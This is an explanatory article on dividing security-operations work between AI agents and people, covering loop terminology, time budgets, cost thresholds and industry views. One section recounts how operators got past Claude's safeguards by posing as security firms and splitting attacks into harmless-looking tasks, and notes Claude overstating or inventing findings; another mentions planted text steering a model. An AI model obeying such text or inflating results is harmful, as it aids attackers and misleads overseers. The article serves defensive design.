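# Human before the loop: dividing security work between fast AI agents and human judgement

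## What human before the loop means

Human before the loop is a way of dividing work between people and fast automated systems. People make the governing decisions before the automated cycle runs, and the system then acts within those decisions without waiting for approval. Military researchers, software companies and commentators on autonomous weapons all use this phrase or a similar one, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In computer security, the approach is useful because attacks and the warnings about them now arrive faster than people can read them, yet some responses do real damage when they are wrong.

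### One alert, from detection to containment

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Suppose shortly after two in the morning a document on an accountant's laptop starts a command shell, and the shell connects to a server that no other machine in the company has ever contacted. A detection tool on the laptop matches the pattern and sends the SOC an alert, a notice of a possible attack. The alert alone doesn't show whether the accountant opened a malicious invoice or the finance department has a new spreadsheet with a badly written macro.

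The next step is triage, which means sorting alerts into those to close, those to investigate and those to act on. This one needs investigation to find out what the shell ran, which account it used and whether the same document reached other mailboxes. An agent can do that work. Here, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with tools such as searches, queries and commands, using the result of one query to decide the next. After two minutes, say, the agent reports that the document came by email from outside the company and that the shell downloaded a second program, which is now trying the accountant's password on the payroll server.

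The next step is containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by disconnecting the laptop from the network or disabling the accountant's account. If the alert was false, the accountant loses a morning's work, but the same mistake on the payroll server could leave the whole company unpaid. The agent may be technically able to act at once, or it may escalate, which means passing the case to a person for a decision. The analyst on call may be asleep or busy with other cases, and the program on the laptop keeps running until she answers.

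### Where the person stands

The loop in these phrases is the cycle that the automated system repeats. The software company Red Hat breaks it into perceiving, deciding, acting and taking in feedback on the result. For the laptop, the prepositions describe when the person decides rather than where the person is.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that write software, uses almost the same definitions. It surveyed a public collection of agent set-ups and found human approval in 36 percent, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. A human before the loop instead decides before the cycle starts and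 before the alert exists.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are easy to confuse. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by cause and effect. The process can't produce a decision without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs anyway. Suppose one SOC tool disconnects the laptop only if the analyst approves, and another disconnects it after sixty seconds unless she objects. The two screens may look nearly identical, but if nobody is at the desk, the laptop stays online under the approval design and goes offline under the veto design.

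Security teams also describe agents by how much independence they have. One scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation, has five steps:

- L0, manual: a person does all the work and AI plays no part.
- L1, advisory: AI recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action.
- L2, supervised: AI performs the action once a person has approved it.
- L3, conditional: AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions and escalations.
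- L4, independent: AI acts on its own, and a person audits the results afterwards.

The step from L2 to L3 transfers the most authority because L3 is the first level at which the agent acts without a person approving the particular action. Each kind of action has its own level, so the same agent can read logs at L4 but disable accounts only at L2. The levels overlap with the four positions but do not match them exactly.

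| Position | When the person decides | What happens to the laptop | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | After the agent's work, before the action | It stays connected until the analyst approves | L2 |
| Human on the loop | While the system acts | The agent disconnects it, and a watching analyst can stop or reverse the action | Part of L3 |
| Human out of the loop | Not during this case | The agent disconnects it, and nobody is placed to intervene | L4 |
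| Human before the loop | Before the alert exists | The agent disconnects it under a decision that a person made earlier for such laptops | L3 |

L3 covers two rows because its short definition includes two human jobs, setting the limits and dealing with whatever falls outside them. An L4 agent may also depend on a human decision, since somebody granted it the authority. The L4 label does not show how narrow that grant was or whether anyone revisits it.

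### Where the phrase comes from

"Human before the loop" has no settled definition, and no standards body or regulator appears to have adopted one. The idea is older than the phrase, and much of its history comes from the debate over autonomous weapons.

AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by an advisory council to the Dutch government, stressed people's role in decisions made before such a weapon is deployed. The council's working definition covered weapons that select and attack targets matching pre-programmed characteristics, with no way for a person to stop the attack once it has begun. In its response of 4 March 2016, the government argued that people still have a clear role because they program the target characteristics and decide whether to use the weapon, which puts them in what it called the "wider loop" of decision-making. A later government statement kept this position,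 saying that people must always be in the wider loop.

Not everyone accepted that this amounts to control. GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, objected that the government should insist on at least a human on the loop, according to the government's written answers to parliament. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) rank five types of interaction between people and weapons from most to least human control. They put last the arrangement that one side offers as a form of human control, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets based on goals that people defined at the planning or activation stage.

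Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* comes closer to the Dutch government's view. It divides control among designers, commanders and operators, and argues that a commander who limits a system to one area, class of target or period of time can have more effect than an operator who intervenes at the last moment, since operators tire and machines may outpace them. It also acknowledges that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how conditions will change after they set the limits. This applies equally to anyone who writes rules for a SOC.

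Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) use the exact phrase in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They reserve "human-before-the-loop" for situations where having a person in the loop is unrealistic or impossible, such as a saturation attack, where many weapons arrive at once. In these situations, people set the values and goals in advance, in a form the machine can interpret. A set of rules may be enough for a predictable system in a bounded setting, and their example is the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that defends a ship at short range. More complex settings need what they call a harm model, a mathematical statement of the values at stake.

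In an earlier article, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO explain that rules alone may fall short because they would have to cover every situation and can conflict. The team proposed a goal function, which gives each goal a weight and scores possible actions against the total. A self-driving car might weigh travel time against comfort, safety and pollution. The team also objected to all the loop phrases, because they suggest a single person who is either inside or outside one unspecified loop. That objection is fair in a SOC, where the person who permits an agent to disconnect laptops, the analyst on call and the manager who reads the weekly report hold different kinds of control over the same agent.

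TNO's researchers also briefly connected their method to computer security. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) lists AI-based countermeasures against cyberattacks among the time-critical operations that need such systems. It places human control in four nested cycles: governance, design, development and operation. Each larger cycle sets terms for the smaller ones, and lessons from the smaller cycles feed back into it.

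Outside the military, the phrase has come to refer more to building AI systems. Red Hat defines it as work that people do before the cycle begins, such as designing models, labelling data and setting parameters, and warns that this set-up may go out of date if nobody reviews it. Red Hat uses a separate term, "human above the loop", for people who set policies and boundaries. An October 2025 post by SAS, the analytics software company, uses the phrase more narrowly to mean that developers test an AI system in a realistic environment before they let it touch live data. In *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, Saxton (2026) places people before the loop when they shape the data and correct the model before it is used. He also reports that a maker of software for autonomous drones describes its human role as "front-loaded", meaning that someone sets how the drones should behave and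 then lets them run.

Testing a model and authorising an action both happen before the agent acts, but they serve different purposes. A developer who finds in testing that an agent misreads server logs can refuse to release it. If an agent is released, someone still has to decide whether it may disconnect an accountant's laptop at two in the morning.

Baum and Laux describe an "anticipatory" mode of control, in which a person sets constraints and the boundaries of authority before the system operates, although they do not use the phrase "human before the loop". They distinguish this mode from ordinary design by three requirements, all of which must be met. The person must be acting on a live decision process, have a particular deployment in view, and be able to inspect the system's behaviour and revise the constraints, so a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. Their example is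 a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for the driver to correct it in the moment. A driver who can adjust the brake's sensitivity still shapes what it will do.

The anticipatory mode is close to human before the loop as a SOC needs the idea. Before an attack, a person writes a rule that states when an agent may act, what it may do and when it must stop or ask. Baum and Laux class this mode as "on the loop" because the person stands outside the process. The fit is imperfect because a car brakes whether or not the driver has touched the setting, whereas an agent with no standing permission to contain anything needs a person to grant it first. Writing the rule also does not make somebody an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense. They require a person who is prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, and someone who writes a rule and never looks at it again would probably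 not qualify.

### Two readings of "agents process, humans decide"

Many proposals for AI in security work divide the work so that agents process information and humans make decisions. Two different designs fit this description. In one, the agent prepares each case and a person then decides it. In the other, a person decides in advance how to handle a whole class of cases, and the agent applies that decision to each case as it arises.

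The difference shows when one adds up the time between the alert and the end of containment. Let *a* be the agent's time to investigate, *w* the time the case waits for a person, *h* the person's time to read and decide, and *c* the time to carry out the action. When a person decides each case, the total is

*a* + *w* + *h* + *c*.

If the investigation takes 2 minutes, the wait 30, the decision 5 and the disconnection 1 (all invented figures), the laptop is offline after 38 minutes. An agent that investigates ten times faster cuts that to a little over 36. Better software barely changes the total because the wait and the decision take up 35 of the 38 minutes. SAS similarly says that when systems must respond very quickly, people cannot react in time to give meaningful oversight.

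If a person has already decided for the class, *w* and *h* drop out of the response. Somebody still spent the time, and probably a good deal more than five minutes, but spent it weeks before the attack. What replaces them is *m*, the time to check the case against the rule:

*a* + *m* + *c*.

If that check takes a second or two, the laptop is offline after about 3 minutes, and the tenfold faster agent now cuts the total to a little over 1 minute. This is why only a decision made in advance removes the human delay from the response, and it does so only for cases that the rules cover. If the rules cover a share *p* of the cases that need containment, the average human delay is (1 − *p*)(*w* + *h*). At 80 percent coverage, the 35 minutes of waiting and deciding fall to an average of 7, but every case outside the rules still takes the full 35.

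Setting rules in advance saves time, but the rules can't take account of details that emerge later. An analyst who decides the laptop case can see that the accountant is halfway through the monthly payroll run, which whoever wrote the rule last month could not. An agent may obey its rule exactly and still do something that nobody who knew the case would have wanted. As Baum and Laux describe it, a reviewer asks whether a particular decision was acceptable, while a person who sets limits asks whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough.

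The TNO paper works through a fictional example of this exchange. Drones carrying grenades approach a military compound while refugees walk towards it. The commander attacks only the drones that are not above the refugees, because exploding grenades could injure or kill people below. Then she loses her video feed. She can keep firing and risk hitting the refugees, stop firing and leave the compound exposed, or switch the defence to fully automatic. She chooses the automatic system, which has instructions not to attack drones above people but is less accurate than a skilled operator. Elands and colleagues add that a person must take back control when the system's objectives and its model of the world do not cover the situation. They also say that the method is still under heavy research, and the example has no trial behind it.

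Taking back control means deciding a particular case under pressure. Even a SOC that writes good advance rules will send its strangest cases to a person and need that person to judge them properly, so both readings need examining. Deciding case by case is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

### Older ideas about dividing the work

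The idea of dividing work between people and machines goes back at least to 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what each does better. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, computing and handling many operations at once. Engineers still call this Fitts's list.

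Several entries are out of date, pattern perception most of all. The list also doesn't specify when people should exercise their judgement, so it applies equally to a decision made at two in the morning and one made the month before. Dividing work by strengths does not guarantee a better result either. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Where the AI was already better than the person, adding the person made the result worse.

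In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed scheme that splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the laptop example, the detection tool acquires the information, the agent analyses it, the analyst selects the response and software carries it out. The analyst is deciding case by case, and every stage except the third is heavily automated.

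A decision made in advance is harder to place in the four stages. A person sets the decision rule for the third stage before an attack, and all four stages then run without a person during it. Someone who observed only the attack would call the system fully automatic. A description of a SOC based on the four stages should therefore include who set the decision rule for each kind of action, and when.

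Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop" itself. They find that writers conflate two kinds of loop that the older engineering literature kept separate. An information loop keeps a person aware of what is happening, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", but the person is not expected to act. A control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and normally changes what the machinery does. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without saying what that human can do.

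They also argue that decision systems have no real loop, because a decision does not normally flow back to the sources of its information. That holds better for a loan application than for a SOC. Disconnecting the laptop changes what the detection tools report next, and the agent can act on the new reports, so there is a loop. Their distinction between informing and controlling still applies to a SOC. Suppose the analyst wakes to a message that the agent disconnected the laptop at 2:04 a.m. The message alone puts her in an information loop. She has some control over this case if she can reconnect the laptop, and she has control over the next one if she can change the rule.

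## Deciding which steps can wait for a person

A person can decide something in the middle of an attack only if the attack leaves enough time. Call *T* the time between the attacker's first action inside the organisation and the harm that the SOC wants to prevent. Within *T*, the SOC has to detect the intrusion, investigate it, decide what to do and do it. The laptop example already had times for the agent's investigation (*a*), the wait for a person (*w*), the person's decision (*h*) and the action (*c*). Adding a detection time *d* gives the budget:

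*d* + *a* + *w* + *h* + *c* < *T*.

Rearranging it gives the time left for the person:

*w* + *h* < *T* − *d* − *a* − *c*.

Suppose the program on the accountant's laptop needs an hour to break into the payroll server, and the detection tool takes 10 minutes to raise an alert. The agent then takes 2 minutes and disconnection takes 1, which leaves 47 minutes for an analyst, so one who needs 35 minutes finishes in time. If the program needs only 20 minutes, the analyst has 7 minutes and finishes 28 minutes too late.

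Detection time is easy to forget because a SOC usually measures its response time from the alert. An analyst can answer every alert promptly and still be too late to stop an attacker who went unnoticed for the first half hour.

One incident also contains several deadlines. Somebody or something has to disconnect the laptop before the payroll server is compromised. Once the laptop is offline, the program on it can do no more damage elsewhere, and people can wait until morning to decide whether to wipe the machine, what to tell the accountant, and whether other staff need new passwords. A designer should therefore work out how much time each step allows, because an incident that is too fast for people at one step may leave them hours at the next.

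### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub, the code-sharing site, for secrets that programs use to sign in to other services. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) details one of these cases. An agent searched public code, found a leaked secret belonging to a company's application, and signed in to the company's Microsoft cloud as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud service that stores passwords and keys.

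A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without human help.

Even on generous assumptions, this leaves a person almost no time. If the victim could see all five minutes and detected the attack after 30 seconds, with the same 2 minutes for investigation and 1 for action, a person would have a minute and a half to notice the case, read it and decide. An opinion article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and security, describes a 20-minute approval window for actions such as isolating a server, which is four times the length of the whole incident.

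The victim had less than the full five minutes to respond, because they include the search on GitHub, which the victim's own tools would not normally see. The first event those tools could have detected was the sign-in, and even that may not have raised an alert. As Help Net Security points out, a valid secret produces a valid sign-in, which tools that look for failed logins do not flag. If the failed requests to the vault were the first suspicious sign, the SOC had 28 seconds. Even the two-minute investigation would then have been too slow, so replacing the analyst with an agent would not have saved the data.

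When only 28 seconds are available, the decision has to be made beforehand. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that the system holding the data should enforce such decisions itself. In its hypothetical example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise one customer's engineering drawings. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, all within the job, and then requests a drawing that belongs to a different customer. People set the limits of the job when they signed the work order. A file service that enforces those limits can refuse that one request and let the rest of the work continue, without establishing whether the vendor made a mistake or an attacker stole its password.

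People may also have had much longer to decide whether to cancel the leaked secret. Help Net Security reports that more than 64 percent of the secrets that the security company GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and the article promotes them, so the figure comes from an interested party. Still, it suggests that many organisations have years to cancel a secret before an agent finds it. Nobody has said how long the secret in Microsoft's case had been public.

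Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five minutes describe one observed case, not the average of the incidents that Microsoft analysed. Because of that case, a SOC can no longer assume that answering every alert within five minutes will always prevent theft. But one case cannot show how often attacks run that fast, which a designer needs to know to estimate what share of attacks a given response time would stop. If seven of an organisation's last ten intrusions took more than an hour to do harm, a 48-minute response would have been in time for at least those seven.

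Other reports from the same month give a wider range. According to Help Net Security, the FBI found that some intrusions using ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI agents run attack tools, went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Much of that range leaves time for a person to step in. (Help Net Security also attributes the five-minute case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft did not tie that case to ARTEX by name.) According to Eurasia Review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, mostly through familiar weaknesses. This supports the view that attacks are getting faster and cheaper, but it doesn't give a value for *T*. Amazon also reported that several long automated attacks failed in a campaign against universities in East Asia.

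Speed can also expose an attacker. Cybersecurity360 reports Microsoft's advice that the most reliable sign of ARTEX is its behaviour, a burst of varied and unusual requests from one source. An attacker who slows down to avoid detection gives the defender a larger *T*.

### The attackers' own approval steps

Attackers also have to decide where to put people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how one group did so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. To get past the model's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that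 looked harmless individually.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few steps: moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, using stolen passwords to reach further systems, and deciding what data to take and keep. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack for it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the operator accounted for at most about 14 percent of the combined time.

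The 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its model. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not any work the operators did elsewhere. It also reports that the operators had to stay involved to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Microsoft similarly observes in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* that attackers, like defenders, typically still have a human in the loop.

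This looks a lot like the division that many SOCs want, with agents doing the long investigation and a person approving the few serious steps. But it suits attackers better, because an operator who takes an hour to approve the next step usually loses little. The target's data will still be there, whereas a defender who waits that long may lose the data. A SOC that copied the attackers' approval steps would be adopting a design that assumes there is time to wait.

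Defenders also cannot rely on attackers' pauses for extra time. In Anthropic's database example, the agent created a backdoor account and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything.

### Time to exploit is a different clock

People arguing about speed often cite much more dramatic numbers. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 9.7 months in 2022, and then to about 10 hours by early 2026. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, which measures the average time from the publication of a flaw to the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day during 2026, and the tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute.

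These figures measure how soon attacks on a new flaw can begin anywhere in the world, not how long an intruder needs after getting into a particular network. Suppose a software maker publishes a flaw at nine on Monday morning and somebody first exploits it at seven that evening. On Thursday an attacker uses it to enter a company that has not installed the fix, and reaches the payroll server 40 minutes later. The company had from Monday to Thursday to install the fix, but the first attack shows that it could have had only 10 hours. Its SOC had 40 minutes to contain the intruder, and would have had the same time if the first attack anywhere had come a year after the flaw was published.

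The two clocks can also run independently. The agent in Microsoft's five-minute case used a leaked secret and needed no new flaw, so faster patching would not have stopped it.

Time to exploit matters for a different decision, which is whether someone must approve each software fix before it goes live. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that having a person review an AI-written fix can take too long when an attacker needs only minutes. In Kyunghyang Shinmun, the head of a South Korean association of information security officers calls for a move from prior approval to real-time control, with reporting afterwards where necessary. Both have a point about fixes, but the time-to-exploit figures of 10 hours and one minute don't measure how long a SOC has to contain an intruder.

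### When to act without waiting

The time budget shows whether a person can decide before the harm occurs, but not whether the agent should act when the person would be late. On the payroll server, a late decision may still be better than a wrong action.

Comparing the expected cost of each choice gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *L* the extra loss that a real attack causes while the case waits for a person, and *C* the cost of acting when there is no attack. If the case waits and the attack is real, the organisation loses *L*, so waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. If the agent acts at once and the alert is false, the organisation loses *C*, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The agent should act at once when waiting costs more:

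*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(*L* + *C*) > *C*, so the condition becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is a threshold. It is close to zero when a mistake would do much less harm than waiting, so the agent should act on slight suspicion. As the harm from a mistake grows far beyond the harm from waiting, the threshold approaches one and the agent should act only when it is nearly certain.

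Two invented cases show how much the thresholds can differ. In both, the loss from waiting is $50,000 and the probability of a real attack is 90 percent. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, while wrongly isolating the server that handles a company's payments costs $500,000.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss while waiting, *L* | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of acting wrongly, *C* | $200 | $500,000 |
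| Threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*) | 0.4% | 91% |
| Expected cost of waiting at *p* = 0.9 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once at *p* = 0.9 | $20 | $50,000 |
| What the agent should do | Isolate at once | Wait for a person |

The agent has equally strong evidence in both cases, but it should act in one and wait in the other. A single confidence setting for the whole SOC, such as "act above 90 percent", would be a poor design. With that setting, the agent would leave many infected laptops online at 89 percent confidence while someone looked for an analyst, but would take down the payment server at 91 percent.

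The laptop decision is also much more robust, because it stays the same for any probability above 0.4 percent. A rough estimate is therefore enough. For the server, a change of one percentage point can reverse the decision. At 92 percent, waiting costs $46,000 and acting costs $40,000, so the agent should isolate the server.

*L* depends on the length of the wait, which connects the rule to the time budget. Suppose the $50,000 builds up evenly over the 35 minutes the analyst needs, or about $1,430 a minute. At *p* = 0.9, the payment server can wait about 39 minutes before waiting becomes the more expensive choice, and the laptop about one second. A SOC that cannot get an analyst to look at the server within 39 minutes should change its staffing or reconsider the rule.

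Losses rarely build up so evenly. In Microsoft's case, there may have been very little loss until the agent reached the vault, and then a great deal at once. *L* also covers only the loss that quick action would prevent. If the attacker has already copied everything on a server, isolating it a few minutes sooner prevents no further loss there, however serious the theft. Isolating it may still be worthwhile if the stolen data includes passwords to other systems.

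The agent usually has options between isolating a server and leaving it alone. Suppose it can block the payment server's traffic to one unfamiliar address while payments continue, and that a mistaken block would cost $5,000. The threshold falls from 91 percent to 9 percent. At *p* = 0.9 the agent should block the address at once and let a person decide whether to isolate the server. Similarly, when the file service refuses one drawing, the action is so narrow that a mistake does little harm. Finding a narrower action will often help a SOC more than raising the agent's confidence from 90 to 95 percent.

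The same comparison can be used to decide what should happen if nobody answers. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for agent builders from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that every approval have a time limit and a safe fallback when it expires, which it says typically means blocking the operation. Blocking makes sense when the operation would delete data or send money, but it can be dangerous when the operation is containment, because the attacker stays connected. If the request to isolate the laptop expires, the safer default is to isolate it.

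### What the rule assumes and leaves out

The rule depends on four assumptions, and a SOC can easily break all of them.

The probability has to be calibrated, which means that about nine in ten of the alerts scored at 0.9 turn out to be real attacks. Errors in the probability matter more for some decisions than for others. Suppose an agent reports 95 percent when the true figure is 80. It isolates the payment server at an expected cost of $100,000, when waiting would have cost $40,000. The same error would not change its decision about the laptop.

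The derivation also assumes that the reviewer always judges the case correctly. If she sometimes makes mistakes, waiting for her is worth less and the threshold should be lower.

Errors have to be independent of one another. A faulty software update could make 3,000 healthy laptops behave like infected ones on the same morning, and an agent that considers each laptop separately would isolate all of them. At $200 each, that would cost $600,000. The true cost would probably be higher, because the $200 estimate assumed that the accountant's colleagues could keep working.

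The last condition is that nobody is provoking the response on purpose. An attacker who learns that the payment server goes offline above a certain score can try to imitate an attack that reaches it. If this works, the company's own defence does half a million dollars of damage in response to some suspicious traffic. An attacker may also plant text that persuades an AI model to treat a dangerous request as routine. AWS warns of this and advises using fixed rules to make the final decision on how risky an action is, rather than a language model exposed to the same untrusted content.

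Even when the assumptions hold, a sum of money leaves out much about what can go wrong. Disconnecting a laptop can be reversed in a minute, but wiping it destroys unsaved work and perhaps the evidence of the attack. Even if the two actions have the same estimated cost, wiping deserves more caution because nobody can undo it if the estimate was too low. The total can also hide how many people are affected. A $500,000 loss to one large company and a missed $100 payment to each of 5,000 families give the same *C*. A law or contract may also require a particular person to authorise an interruption, or require the company to stop a leak of personal data immediately, whatever the expected costs.

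Context the agent lacks is harder to deal with, because it can change *C* without anyone noticing. Disconnecting the accountant's laptop during the payroll run might cost $20,000 instead of $200, which raises the threshold from 0.4 percent to 29 percent. An agent that is 90 percent sure should still act, but one that is 20 percent sure should now wait. If nobody has told it about the payroll run, it will disconnect the laptop anyway.

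AWS's own starting point uses approval tiers without calculating expected costs. Agents can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and actions such as deleting data or sending messages outside the organisation need stricter approval. These tiers are easier to explain and audit than a formula, and they cover some of what the formula misses, such as how hard deletion is to undo. But they are based on the damage the agent could do and leave out the damage the attacker does while the agent waits for approval. Isolating the laptop changes a live system, so a reviewer would have to approve it. Waiting for that approval would have an expected cost of $45,000, to avoid an expected cost of $20. A SOC could start from the tiers and then use the threshold to find actions like this one that should not wait.

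### Where people accept autonomy

In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues surveyed 103 people about how much autonomy an AI teammate should have in incident response, the work of investigating and containing attacks. Each person read ten short scenarios and judged how much autonomy was appropriate. The researchers then interviewed 22 of the participants about how an agent that changes its level of autonomy would affect the team.

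The researchers concluded that a team could set the agent's autonomy for each phase of the work, based on how formal the procedures and how predictable the tasks are. For example, it would make sense to give the agent more independence in collecting the same logs after every alert than in working out why an attacker chose the accountant. The participants also cared about how the agent shifts between levels of autonomy, and the researchers call flexible, human-like adaptation vital to an effective team.

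This partly agrees with the threshold rule. When work is predictable, a SOC has many similar past cases from which to estimate *p* and *C*. But mistakes in predictable work can still be expensive. A company may have a precise, well-rehearsed procedure for isolating its payment server, but isolating it on a false alarm would still cost $500,000. A designer who gave an agent autonomy wherever there was a formal procedure would let it isolate that server without a person's approval.

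The study also measured what people find acceptable in written scenarios. It did not test whether teams that divided the work this way stopped more attacks. Acceptance still matters because analysts who distrust an agent may switch it off or repeat all its work, and either would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

### The dispute at RSAC 2026

IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reports that security executives disagreed openly about human approval at the RSAC 2026 Conference, a large industry meeting in March. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that having a human in the loop on many defence processes was "just too slow" against an attack run by agents. Emma Smith, head of security at Vodafone, argued instead that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on automated ones that they can prove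 over time. She does not see a human in the loop as a long-term solution for operations at scale. Shaun Khalfan, head of security at PayPal, said that his company had already removed people from "some high-confidence use cases".

Others would not go that far. Erez Yalon, head of security research at the software-testing company Checkmarx, said that many organisations lack the maturity to let AI control their security and that he found it hard to consider removing people completely. David Boda, chief security officer of the British lender Nationwide Building Society, would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he thought it was his job to make that possible in future because organised crime would adopt the technology too.

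Much of this disagreement arises because the speakers are discussing different amounts of work. Khalfan described a few kinds of case in which PayPal is confident, while Yalon and Boda rejected handing over the whole defence. Someone could agree with all three and let an agent isolate laptops but not payment servers. DeSouza's point about speed is right for attacks like the five-minute case but too broad for the many steps that can wait until morning. Google Cloud also sells security products. In IT Brew's reporting, none of the speakers gave figures on what happened after a company removed human approval.

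Yalon's objection is the most useful one for a designer because a SOC can check whether it applies. An organisation that does not know which of its servers handle payments cannot estimate *C*. If it also keeps no record of which past alerts were real, it cannot calibrate *p*. It may still face attacks that leave no time for a person, but it would be guessing at its thresholds. Such an organisation could sensibly begin with actions like isolating a laptop, where even a bad guess leads to the right decision.

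Randall Degges of the software company Snyk described to IT Brew a test for when to remove the person from the process. A company logs every decision the AI makes, and a reviewer marks whether she would have made the same one. As agreement approaches 100 percent, engineers become comfortable letting the agent act alone.

Logging and comparing decisions is a sensible start, and it takes little extra work while people still approve everything. But the agreement rate is a poor basis for the final choice, because it measures how closely the agent matches the reviewer, including her mistakes, and counts every disagreement equally. Suppose the agent and the reviewer agree on 990 of 1,000 decisions, and in the other 10 the agent wrongly isolates a machine. Those mistakes cost $2,000 if all 10 machines are laptops and $5 million if they are payment servers, but the agreement rate is 99 percent in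 both cases.

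## Giving triage and investigation to agents

An agent that only reads logs changes nothing on the machines it investigates, so investigation is often the first work that a SOC hands over. There is also a lot of it to do. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. At five minutes each, 3,000 alerts would keep about 30 analysts busy for a full shift every day. Most organisations probably receive far fewer. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff, conducted for the vendor Prophet Security, in which the median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day.

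### One alert, step by step

The agent in the laptop example went from the alert to a report in two minutes. It took several steps, each of which can introduce a different kind of error.

An investigation starts with collecting records from the laptop, the mail system, the login service and the network. An analyst opens these one after another, while an agent can query all of them at once. Gaps in the records can mislead the agent. If the laptop stopped sending logs at 2:03, a search for later commands finds nothing, and the agent may report that nothing happened. A security tool's own status can also mislead it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Intezer ran live memory scans for 82,000 alerts and found active infections in 2,600 cases. In 51 percent of those, the detection tool had already marked the threat as "mitigated", so an agent that relied on that label would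 have stopped investigating while the infection was still active.

Next, the agent adds context by looking up who owns the laptop, what she normally runs and which servers she can reach. This takes seconds, but the results are only as accurate as the company's records. If the inventory still lists the payroll server as a test machine, the agent will treat a break-in there as minor. Attacks can also come through a trusted sender. The Hacker News describes a campaign that sent threatening messages through PayPal's real payment-request system, so the emails passed every standard check on the sender. An agent that assumed any message from a genuine sender was harmless would have let them through.

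The agent then links the alert to other events by searching every mailbox for the same document and every network log for the same unfamiliar server. Speed helps most here, because an agent can compare thousands of alerts while a person can compare a handful. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) treats this linking, or correlation, as a separate stage. It sorts 119 research records into filtering, triage, correlation and the use of generative AI to add explanation.

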